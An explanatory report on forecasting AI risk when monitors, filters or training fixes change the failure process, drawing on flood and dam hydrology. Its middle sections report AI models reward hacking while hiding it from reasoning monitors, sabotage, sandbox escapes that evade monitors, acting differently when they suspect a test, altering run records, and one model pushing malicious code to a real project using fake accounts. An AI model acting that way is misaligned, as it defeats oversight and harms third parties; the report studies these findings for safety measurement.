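# Forecasting AI risks when safety interventions change the underlying risk process

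## Why can a safeguard make an earlier risk estimate wrong?

Risk forecasting means estimating how often harmful events will happen over a future period and how much harm they will do. Hydrologists forecast floods this way, and reliability engineers forecast pump and valve failures. Insurers, regulators and AI developers now want similar estimates for AI systems, such as how many times a month a customer-service agent will give out someone's private data, or how likely a coding agent is to delete a company's database within the year.

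Forecasters usually estimate risk by fitting a probability distribution to the number and size of past events, then using it to predict future ones. This works only while the process that produces the events stays the same. A safeguard, meaning any measure intended to lower the risk, is designed to change that process. An estimate that was right before a safeguard was introduced can therefore be wrong afterward, even if the forecaster scales it down to allow for the improvement.

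### Rates, exposure and the 100-year flood

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Severity is how much harm an event does, measured in deaths, dollars or another unit fixed beforehand.

Reliability engineers use the term hazard rate narrowly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, a list of terms for analysing equipment failures, applies it to things that can fail only once. It is the chance that a part which has survived until now fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. For a system that can fail, return to service and fail again, the glossary uses a failure rate λ, where λΔt is roughly the expected number of failures in a short time Δt. An AI service can also fail repeatedly,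 so for AI it is useful to define hazard rate more broadly, as the expected number of harmful events per unit of time or use at a given moment.

Exposure is how much there is that could be harmed or go wrong, such as the number of people living on a floodplain or the number of sessions an AI runs. The unit of exposure affects whether a failure rate appears to change. If a service still records 50 failures a month after its traffic doubles, its monthly rate is the same but its rate per session has halved.

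For rare and severe events, forecasters often use the annual exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a given size occurs in a year. The return period is its inverse, so a flood with a 1 percent chance each year is called a "100-year flood". Two such floods can come in consecutive years, according to the US Geological Survey's public explainer *Floods*, though the name leads many people to expect 99 safe years after one. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

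That sum assumes the 1 percent holds in all 30 years. A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they change. USGS notes that return periods shift when people impound or divert a river's flow, so hydrologists have to recalculate them.

Hydrologists disagree about how far to trust stationarity as a default. In *On critiques of “Stationarity is dead”*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) answered critics of their claim that a changing climate had ended it. One reply, *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, argues that the announcement is premature because almost every time series has some stationary part. Whoever is right about rivers, the reply contains a useful point for safeguards, which is that forecasting across a change requires something that stays steady through it. With a new filter, the stream of attempts that reaches it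 or the share of each kind of attempt that it stops might stay steady, but the total number of failures is unlikely to.

### What a safeguard can alter

Three kinds of safeguard matter most here. A monitor checks what an AI does or writes and flags or stops suspect behaviour. It is often a second model that scores each proposed action for risk. A filter is a classifier that blocks certain requests to a model or certain outputs from it. A training fix is further training meant to remove an unwanted behaviour from the model itself.

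Their effects are easiest to keep apart if one writes expected harm as a product:

expected harm = exposure × failures per unit of use × share that gets past the safeguard × harm per failure that gets past

A service that runs 2 million sessions a month and fails once in 2,000 sessions has 1,000 failures a month. If a safeguard lets an eighth of them through and each of those costs $100, the expected harm is $12,500 a month.

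Formulas of this type are common. Road-safety researchers describe their subject by exposure, risk and consequence (Nilsson, 2004, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a harmful sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and how much harm results. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do much the same for each route an attacker might take and then add up the results, with a multiplier for how widely the developer has released the model. Using a separate factor for the safeguard's leakage makes it easier to see which other factors change with it.

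A filter directly reduces the share of harmful requests that get through. It may also increase the number of attempts, because people can rephrase blocked requests and try again.

A monitor also changes the share of failures that get through, and it can reduce the harm per failure by stopping an agent partway. If the agent knows about the monitor, the failure rate may also change. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with a monitor scoring their commands and a gate acting on the scores. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 episodes aborted, more than predicted from logs of unannounced runs.

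A training fix is meant to reduce the number of failures per unit of use, but it can also change how bad the worst failures are. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) score how close a model comes to failure on each input and examine the upper tail of those scores, which contains the rare worst cases. Training that lowers every score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the tail. Other training does, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the old tail will then misjudge the new worst case. A fix can also change the share of failures that an existing monitor misses, if the remaining behaviour looks different from what the monitor was trained to catch.

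Exposure can change with any of the three. An operator who trusts a new safeguard may open the service to more people or give the AI riskier work.

### A filter and 1,000 failures

Suppose 900 of the service's 1,000 monthly failures are ordinary and 100 are hard to catch. The operator installs a filter that stops 95 percent of the ordinary failures and 20 percent of the hard ones. Traffic and behaviour otherwise stay the same.

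| Kind of failure | Before | Share stopped | After | Forecast from the overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 45 | 112.5 |
| Hard to catch | 100 | 20% | 80 | 12.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 125 | 125 |

Total failures have fallen by 87.5 percent, but hard failures have fallen by only 20 percent, so their share of the total has risen from 10 percent to 64 percent.

The last column shows the forecast made by applying the overall fall to each kind of failure. The forecast for hard failures is 12.5 a month, less than a sixth of the actual 80. The errors for the two kinds cancel in the bottom row, so checking the forecast against the total would not reveal them.

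The mistake matters more if hard failures also do more harm. If an ordinary failure costs $100 and a hard one $2,000, monthly harm falls 43 percent, from $290,000 before the filter to $164,500 after it. Scaling the old harm by the overall fall in the number of failures would instead give $36,250. The average cost of a failure rises from $290 to $1,316, even though each type costs the same as before, because the filter removes most of the ordinary failures.

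The same error can distort estimates of a rare disaster's return period, the average time between occurrences. Suppose one hard failure in 12,000 sets off a serious incident. At the old rate of 1,200 hard failures a year, there was one incident every ten years on average. With the filter, there is one every 12.5 years. A forecaster who applied the overall fall in failures to hard failures would predict one every 80 years.

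If g is the chance that a failure gets past the filter and h is the harm it does if it gets past, then the expected harm per original failure is the average of g × h. This equals the average of g times the average of h, plus the covariance between them. Scaling the earlier risk estimate by the overall fall in failures leaves out the covariance. The omission doesn't matter if the filter stops the same share of every kind of failure, or if harm is unrelated to how hard a failure is to catch. Otherwise, the forecast is too low if more harmful failures are more likely to get past the filter, and too high if they are less likely to. Skilled attackers are probably better than unskilled ones at both evading filters and doing damage, so forecasts of misuse seem more likely to be too low, but this has to be measured.

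Uneven effects like this also occur outside AI. According to USGS, paving land increases small, frequent floods much more than large, rare ones, because in a large flood the soil is already saturated and sheds water much as asphalt does. A dam, too, may hold back a moderate flood but let through much of an extreme one. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that changes in rare but consequential cases can matter even while aggregate performance stays stable.

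### Four changes that look alike in a falling count

When the number of recorded failures drops after a safeguard goes in, at least four things may have happened, alone or together.

The simplest reason is that the safeguard reduces the number of failures. If it removes the same share of every kind of failure, the forecaster only needs to multiply the old estimate by the share that remains.

The safeguard may have changed the mix of mild and severe failures, as with the filter above. The forecaster then needs a separate estimate for each kind of failure. If failures differ by degree, the forecaster instead needs a response curve, which shows how much of an event gets past the safeguard given the event's size or difficulty.

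A safeguard may also cause displacement, where one kind of harm falls but harm of another kind, or in another place or time, rises. A person blocked by a filter may go to a different service, and a blocked agent may find a different route. Zhao and colleagues tested gates that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. For one gate, assuming that every refusal ended the episode gave an estimate of harm in 10.0 percent of episodes. When the gate ran live, harm occurred in 16.5 percent, because an agent can still do damage after a refusal.

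Finally, the safeguard may have changed the share of failures that are recorded. Imagine a service with 1,000 failures a month, half of which appear in the operator's logs. A new monitor prevents 300 of them and detects 90 percent of the rest. Recorded failures rise from 500 to 630, while actual failures fall from 1,000 to 700. The opposite error is more dangerous. A training fix may remove the signs a monitor uses to recognise a behaviour but leave some of the behaviour in place, so that recorded failures fall faster than actual failures.

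### Why a longer record does not help

Collecting more data from before the filter reduces the random error that comes from counting a limited number of events, but it doesn't account for the filter's effect. If failures arrive independently, a year of those records puts the old rate of hard failures at 100 a month, give or take about 6. Ten years of records would reduce that margin to about 2. The rate is now 80, however, so the longer record only makes the forecaster more confident in the outdated figure of 100. Statisticians call the gap between 100 and 80 bias, which is the difference between what an estimator gives on average and the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

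The forecaster also cannot work out the correction from the old record. For example, two services might have identical logs, with 100 hard failures a month. If one installs a filter that stops 20 percent of these failures and the other installs a filter that stops 90 percent, the first will then have 80 a month and the second will have 10. The old record is compatible with both outcomes, so on its own it only supports a forecast of between 0 and 100 hard failures a month, and even that range assumes that the filter creates no new failures.

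Zhao and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked whether a log of 7,200 episodes, from an agent whose gate let every command through, could settle whether to approve two stricter refuse-and-retry gates. Approval required 95 percent confidence that harm would occur in at most 25 percent of episodes and success in at least 37 percent. The log was consistent with harm rates of 24.4 to 34.5 percent under one gate and 10.0 to 45.1 percent under the other. Both ranges extend above and below the 25 percent maximum, so the log could not settle either decision. Thousands more episodes would not have narrowed the ranges much, because the original gate never refused a command and the log therefore had no record of what the agent does after a refusal.

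Missing fields in a log cause a similar problem. A gate that ends an episode prevents only the harm that would have come after the stop, so estimating its effect requires knowing when harm occurred. With 300 test episodes and a log that recorded the timing of harm, the researchers could certify that harm would stay below 6.4 percent. Without the timing, they could certify only that it would stay below 15.9 percent. Collecting more episodes without the timing would not resolve the ambiguity.

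Old data is even less useful when the model itself is replaced. Given the inputs and random seeds of 99 logged episodes, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none, so the log could not show how the new model would behave. A training fix usually changes a model less than a new release does, so more of the old data may still apply. But wherever the fixed model acts differently from its predecessor, the old log can no longer be used to predict what happens next.

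Large records can also lack the rare cases that make up most of the remaining risk once a safeguard has removed the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a type of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. When they extrapolated from a small sample of real user prompts marked as toxic, they underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tried.

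The old record is still partly useful because it describes the failures that will reach the safeguard. In the filter example, it supplies the 900 and the 100, but the 95 percent and the 20 percent have to come from trying the safeguard. This can take less work than starting over. Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the sandbox before risky steps and reran only the episodes that each new gate would have interrupted. They predicted harm of 27.9 and 15.8 percent for the two gates, compared with 28.8 and 16.5 percent when the gates ran live. With the log already collected, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide both cases.

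## What happens to AI failures after a monitor, filter or training fix is introduced?

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and government testers published results from trying safeguards on AI models. Few of these results come from changing the safeguard alone. Most compare one model release with the next, and a new release usually brings new abilities, new training and new filters together, so a fall in failures between releases can have several causes.

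### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitors read this text because a model often mentions there that it is about to do something it shouldn't. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for bad behaviour to the chain of thought during a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

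The behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A coding model might write a program that passes the grader's tests and does nothing else. The run was small and separate from the training of any production model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

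The last two figures are easy to misread as rates of hacking, but they are shares of the hacks that took place. If the number of hacks grew in step with the tell-tale features, the change looks like this:

| Per 100 hacks at the start | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | +310% |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |

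A monitor that searched the model's reasoning for hacking words would have recorded 61 percent fewer of them, while hacking probably rose by about a quarter. A forecaster who cut the old hacking rate by 61 percent would underestimate the new one by a factor of about three. The penalty reduced how much of the hacking the monitor could record. The number of hacking words also fell much more than the number of hacks the model mentioned, so the model may have described those hacks more briefly or stopped discussing hacks it considered and rejected.

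Reasoning can change during training for other reasons, so Google compared this run with a similar one done after the developers had removed the reasoning from view. Hacking words stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty is the likely cause of their decline. The comparison covers only the words, so it can't show whether the penalty also caused the extra hacking. Training rewards any hack that succeeds, and hacking might have grown by 26 percent without the penalty. Two small runs also can't establish how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

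Something similar could have gone unnoticed in other models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, could control the content of its own reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. An operator who monitored the model's reasoning would have had no estimate of how much the monitor might miss.

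### Safety training that works in chat

A training fix can also correct a model's behavior in the setting where the developer applied it but leave its behavior in another setting unchanged. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including attempting sabotage.

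The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. The training changed the mix of failures much as the filter did in the earlier example, with chat failures as the ordinary kind and agentic failures as the hard kind. A developer who tested only in chat would have seen a success and might have assumed the same improvement in agents, which can do more damage.

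More varied safety training did help, which fits the explanation that the first round covered too narrow a range of situations. The result therefore may not hold for a developer who already trains on agentic tasks. Anthropic still treats the general problem as open. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that misbehaviour appearing only in some contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. But the company rates the expected harm from unknown misbehaviour of this kind as low.

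### Filters and the effort needed to get past them

The best evidence of failures falling without obvious harm elsewhere comes from filters. A filter can let a harmful exchange through or block a harmless one, and a developer can always reduce either error by accepting more of the other. A real improvement lowers one error rate without raising the other.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer as the model produces it. The filters target jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce content it should refuse, and mainly universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. Developers train the filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and acceptable content, so they can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating more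 examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) introduced the next version in January 2026. Its filter judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation instead of separately. To save compute, a lightweight filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The finished system uses a fortieth of the compute that the conversation-reading filter used on its own. It refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic, far less than the previous generation did. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found an attack that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

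Here the filter seems to have reduced the number of failures, and wrongful refusals fell at the same time. But finding no successes in 1,700 hours does not show that the success rate is zero. If successes came at random and at a constant rate, the test would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one per 570 hours of effort. A thousand people who each tried for an hour would exceed 570 hours in a single day. A constant rate is also doubtful, because attackers learn from their failures and from each other.

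The criterion for success was also strict. An attack that drew full answers to three of the eight questions would not count as a success, though one full answer might be enough to cause harm. The testers' job was to attack this system, so they could not switch to another company's model, as a frustrated attacker might. The test showed no displacement, but it could not detect attackers moving to other models.

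The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. According to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied from company to company.

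Making a safeguard take 40 times as long to bypass won't necessarily cut failures to a fortieth, because the number of failures depends on how long people keep trying. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to get past a safeguard. Of these, 900 give up within an hour, 90 within five hours, and 10 keep going for days. If a bypass takes ten minutes to find, nearly all of them succeed. If it takes 40 times as long, which is six hours and 40 minutes, only the 10 most persistent do. Dividing 1,000 by 40 gives 25, which is too high here but would be too low if 100 of the 1,000 kept going for days, since all 100 would succeed.

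The forecaster therefore needs to know how much effort attackers are willing to make, which can't be learned from testing the safeguard alone. The mix of failures also changes in the example, because everyone who still gets through is unusually determined. If one of them shares a universal jailbreak, other attackers need almost no effort to get through, and most of the reduction in failures disappears until the developer blocks that method.

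### What a fall in blocked requests means

Anthropic's recent releases show how ambiguous a filter's own records can be. The company sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Mythos has looser filters, and only approved organisations can use it.

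Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model's filters blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the number of blocked requests fell a further 55 percent in early tests of Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

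When a new filter blocks fewer requests than the old one, it may be making fewer mistakes or missing more harmful requests. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests and the new one blocks 450 of them. If 950 of the original blocks were mistakes, the new filter could have released 550 harmless requests and no harmful ones. If only 300 were mistakes, at least 250 of the released requests are harmful. The number of blocks is the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs to check a sample of the released requests by hand to tell which case applies.

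A policy change can also lower the filter's count, even if the filter's accuracy stays the same. From version 5.1, Fable lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so these requests no longer belong to the category the filter should block.

The filters increase exposure, because without them Anthropic would offer the model only to approved users. Comparing Fable with Mythos therefore also means comparing a large public with a small vetted group. Fable could have fewer failures per request than Mythos but more in total.

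### Monitors and a changing model

A monitor's performance can get worse even if nobody changes the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the term monitorability for the extent to which monitors can catch a given system. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

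凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives detailed figures from this work. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test could solve only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if the model can do the relevant thinking without writing it down, and models can now do much more thinking without writing it down than before.

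AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled to keep doing it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do so unprompted. Without that figure, a forecaster cannot convert the test results into a rate of hidden failures.

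AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

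The 45 percent excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. Across all runs, about 16 percent ended in an undetected escape. An earlier model that never refused could have reached almost 15 percent, so the risk per run may have barely changed. If the earlier models also refused often, it has risen. Mythos 5.2 made fewer attempts than it might have, but a larger share of them got past the monitor. A forecast based only on the refusals would therefore be too low, while someone who saw only the 45 percent could conclude that the risk had tripled.

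These numbers may not apply directly to the product, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the escapes a model refuses to attempt may differ in difficulty from those it attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and it seems to miss a smaller share of escapes as they become more complex. This is encouraging for operators who combine safeguards, since a stronger sandbox should force an agent into the complex actions that the monitor catches.

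A monitor can also affect the record simply because the agent knows about it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Announcing a gate changed what agents did in the sandbox experiment by Zhao and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's result concerns what its agents wrote. They may have planned less, or they may have planned as much and written less of it down. Only the second would make the monitor miss more, and a word count alone can't show which happened.

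OpenAI has also reported that some of its agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an outside model evaluator, found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. Monitors that read reasoning can evidently still catch serious misbehaviour, including attempts to weaken the monitoring. But the share they catch depends on both the monitor and the model, so operators need to measure it again when the model changes.

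### From 39 percent to 3.1 percent

The largest fall in a measured failure rate comes from Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2. The company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the rate was 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.

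The twelvefold fall in the failure rate could be the result of a successful training fix, but Mythos 5.2 is also unusually alert to being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, it considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, it would fail less often in tests than in use, and the fall would partly reflect a change in what the test measures.

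The possible size of this effect follows from a short formula. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios in which the model recognises the test:

measured rate = *a* × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it does not

The rate that matters most for deployment is how often the model misbehaves when it does not think it is being tested. If recognising a test makes no difference, that rate is the measured 3.1 percent. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so all the failures come from the remaining scenarios. With *a* at 96 percent, those are 4 percent of the total, and the model would have to misbehave in 77.5 percent of them to produce the measured rate.

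That worst case relies on two doubtful steps. The 96 percent comes from a different test, and it counts every run in which the model considered the question, regardless of what it concluded or whether this affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical review of Anthropic's evidence, includes a more relevant figure. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of its behavioural audits with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

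If *a* is 43 percent, the worst case drops from 77.5 percent to 5.4 percent. The deployment forecast therefore depends heavily on how often recognition affects behaviour, and the two available figures lead to very different results. The lower figure is closer to the quantity used in the formula, but it comes from other scenarios, and the tools could miss some awareness.

The same figures suggest that most of the fall from 39 percent was real. Even if recognition stopped the misbehaviour completely, and Mythos 5 recognised tests about as often as Mythos 5.1 did, an increase in recognition from 35 to 43 percent would lower the measured rate only to about 34 percent, not to 3.1 percent. Test awareness also shaped Opus 5.5's choices less often than those of Mythos 5.2, yet its failure rate was almost as low. If recognition were driving the results, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse.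 Better training is a likelier explanation for most of the improvement.

The evidence that the failure rate fell comes from comparing models in the same test, so it doesn't establish the rate in deployment. To apply the 3.1 percent figure to ordinary use, a forecaster would need to know how differently the model behaves when nothing suggests a test, and cheema argues that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that difference. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic itself says the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Running the same scenarios in versions that look more and less like a test would help, if researchers can make some of them realistic enough.

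If Anthropic's and AISI's sandbox results are combined, attempts to leave the sandbox fell about twelvefold, while the share of attempts that the monitor missed at least tripled. Undetected attempts would then have fallen at most about fourfold. The two tests used different tasks, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, a forecast that included the fall in attempts but assumed the old detection rate would be too optimistic.

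### When a model thinks the targets are simulated

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard for such tests, and its cybersecurity filters were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

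*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attacks, then believing it was in a test made the model fail more often, and tests would overstate the risk in ordinary use. The formula above also allows for this, since the failure rate can be higher when the model recognises a test than when it doesn't.

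Other results from the investigation suggest that the model's remarks about simulation may have accompanied the attacks without causing them. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such failures as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A forecaster who removed every run in which the model mentioned a test would probably discard genuine failures.

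Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. Better training would mean fewer failures, while greater awareness might lower the attack rate only in tests. Training and awareness changed together between releases, so comparing releases can't settle the question.

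The original incident also involved only 43 runs. Nine of them, or 21 percent, went out of bounds, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Even a newer model that did nothing out of bounds in 43 runs could have a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

AISI has since tightened its testing environment and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Far fewer of its tests should now affect real people, even if the models behave as before. Someone who counted only incidents with real victims would see an improvement and might attribute it to the models rather than to the tighter restrictions.

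Anthropic's risk rating has changed less than its test results. In September 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Two months later, although the sandbox figure had fallen to 3.1 percent, it still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Pogorelec.

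## How do engineers re-estimate floods after a dam is built?

AI safeguards are hard to evaluate partly because the safeguard, the model and the test often change together. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate floods below a dam, since a run of small floods after the dam is built could be due to the dam or to dry weather. But they can usually work out how much water would have come down the river without the dam. They can then separately estimate how often large floods reach the dam and how the dam changes them.

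### From the natural river to the regulated one

A river is regulated if dams or diversions control its flow. To estimate floods on such a river, engineers start with the unregulated record, meaning the flows that would have occurred without the dams. Until a dam opens, a gauge measures these flows directly. After that, engineers reconstruct them by adding any water the reservoir held back to the gauged flow and subtracting any extra water it released.

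Ergish (2010), in *Flood Frequency Analysis for Regulated Watersheds*, describes the rest of the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Take the largest unregulated flow in each year and fit a probability distribution to these maxima. US engineers normally use the log-Pearson type III distribution, which has three parameters: the mean, standard deviation and skew of the logarithms of the flows. The fitted curve gives an unregulated flow for each annual exceedance probability.
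2. Run floods of many sizes through a computer model of the reservoir that stores and releases water according to the dam's operating rules.
3. Plot the highest flow below the dam in each flood against the unregulated flow. This is the dam's response curve, which hydrologists call a peak flow transform.
4. For each probability, use the response curve to convert the unregulated flow into a regulated one. Together these points form the regulated frequency curve.

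If the unregulated flow with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year is 1,000 cubic metres per second, and the response curve converts 1,000 into 600, then the new 100-year flow is 600 cubic metres per second. More generally, if q_p is the unregulated flow with annual exceedance probability *p* and g is the response curve, the regulated flow with that probability is g(q_p). This is exact only if larger floods never produce smaller outflows and floods of equal size always produce equal outflows.

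Because the fitted distribution doesn't depend on the dam and the response curve doesn't depend on how often floods occur, an engineer can change the operating rules in the model and recompute the hazard without waiting decades for new floods. The filter in the earlier example had a response curve with only two points, one for ordinary failures and one for hard ones. Separating the two parts is safer for dams than for filters, because a dam doesn't affect the storms upstream, whereas a filter may lead people to change their requests.

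Many records contain no floods large enough to show how the dam would handle an extreme one, so engineers scale up the largest floods they have. Ergish cites a US Army manual that recommends multiplying a flood by no more than two or three. Engineers also have to assume how full the reservoir is when a flood arrives, and they commonly treat all the space set aside for floodwater as empty.

How well a reservoir controls a flood depends on the flood's volume as well as its peak. A reservoir may have room for a short flood with a high peak but be filled by a lower one that lasts a week. Engineers therefore measure unregulated floods by their average flow over a critical duration, which is the number of days over which average flow best predicts the peak below the dam. On California's Feather River, Ergish used three days for a site just below the junction with the Yuba River and one day for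 a site just above it.

### A reservoir that fills up

Suppose a dam protects a town where the river overflows its banks above 700 cubic metres per second. The operators let water through up to that rate and store the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each flood is a steady flow lasting two days. The reservoir starts empty and can store about 121 million cubic metres, enough to hold back 700 cubic metres per second for two days.

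The dam reduces floods of both 1,000 and 1,300 cubic metres per second to 700. At 1,400, the reservoir fills just as the flood ends. A larger flood fills it before the flood ends, and the operators then have to release water as fast as it arrives.

| Chance in a year | Flow into reservoir | Highest flow below dam | Smooth curve fitted below dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 470 | 470 | 440 |
| 1 in 5 | 700 | 700 | 600 |
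| 1 in 10 | 850 | 700 | 700 |
| 1 in 20 | 990 | 700 | 800 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,180 | 700 | 930 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,320 | 700 | 1,030 |
| 1 in 200 | 1,460 | 1,460 | 1,120 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,640 | 1,640 | 1,250 |

The flow below the dam stays at 700 from the 1-in-5 flood to the 1-in-100 flood, then more than doubles by the 1-in-200 flood. Ergish found the same general shape for a dam operated under this rule. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and manages flood defences, likewise advises in *ETL 1110-2-537* that a regulated frequency curve should approach the inflow curve as the reservoir's effect diminishes.

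Suppose an engineer ignores the inflows and fits a smooth curve to the yearly peaks below the dam. The reservoir overflows about once in 150 years on average, so a 30-year record has roughly a four in five chance of containing no overflow. No peak in such a record exceeds 700. The last column of the table shows the result of fitting a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for yearly maxima, to a typical record without an overflow. The inflows also follow a Gumbel distribution, so the curve suits the river itself, but the dam has changed the shape of the data downstream.

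The smooth curve is too high for the 1-in-100 flood and too low for the 1-in-200 flood. It puts the yearly chance of a flow of 1,460 at about 1 in 2,300, less than a tenth of the true figure. If the 30 years include one flood of that size, the whole curve moves up, and the estimate for the 1-in-100 flood becomes about 1,280 instead of 700. A more flexible curve could follow the flat stretch more closely, but a record that stops at 700 doesn't show where the climb begins, which depends on the size of the reservoir and how its operators use it.

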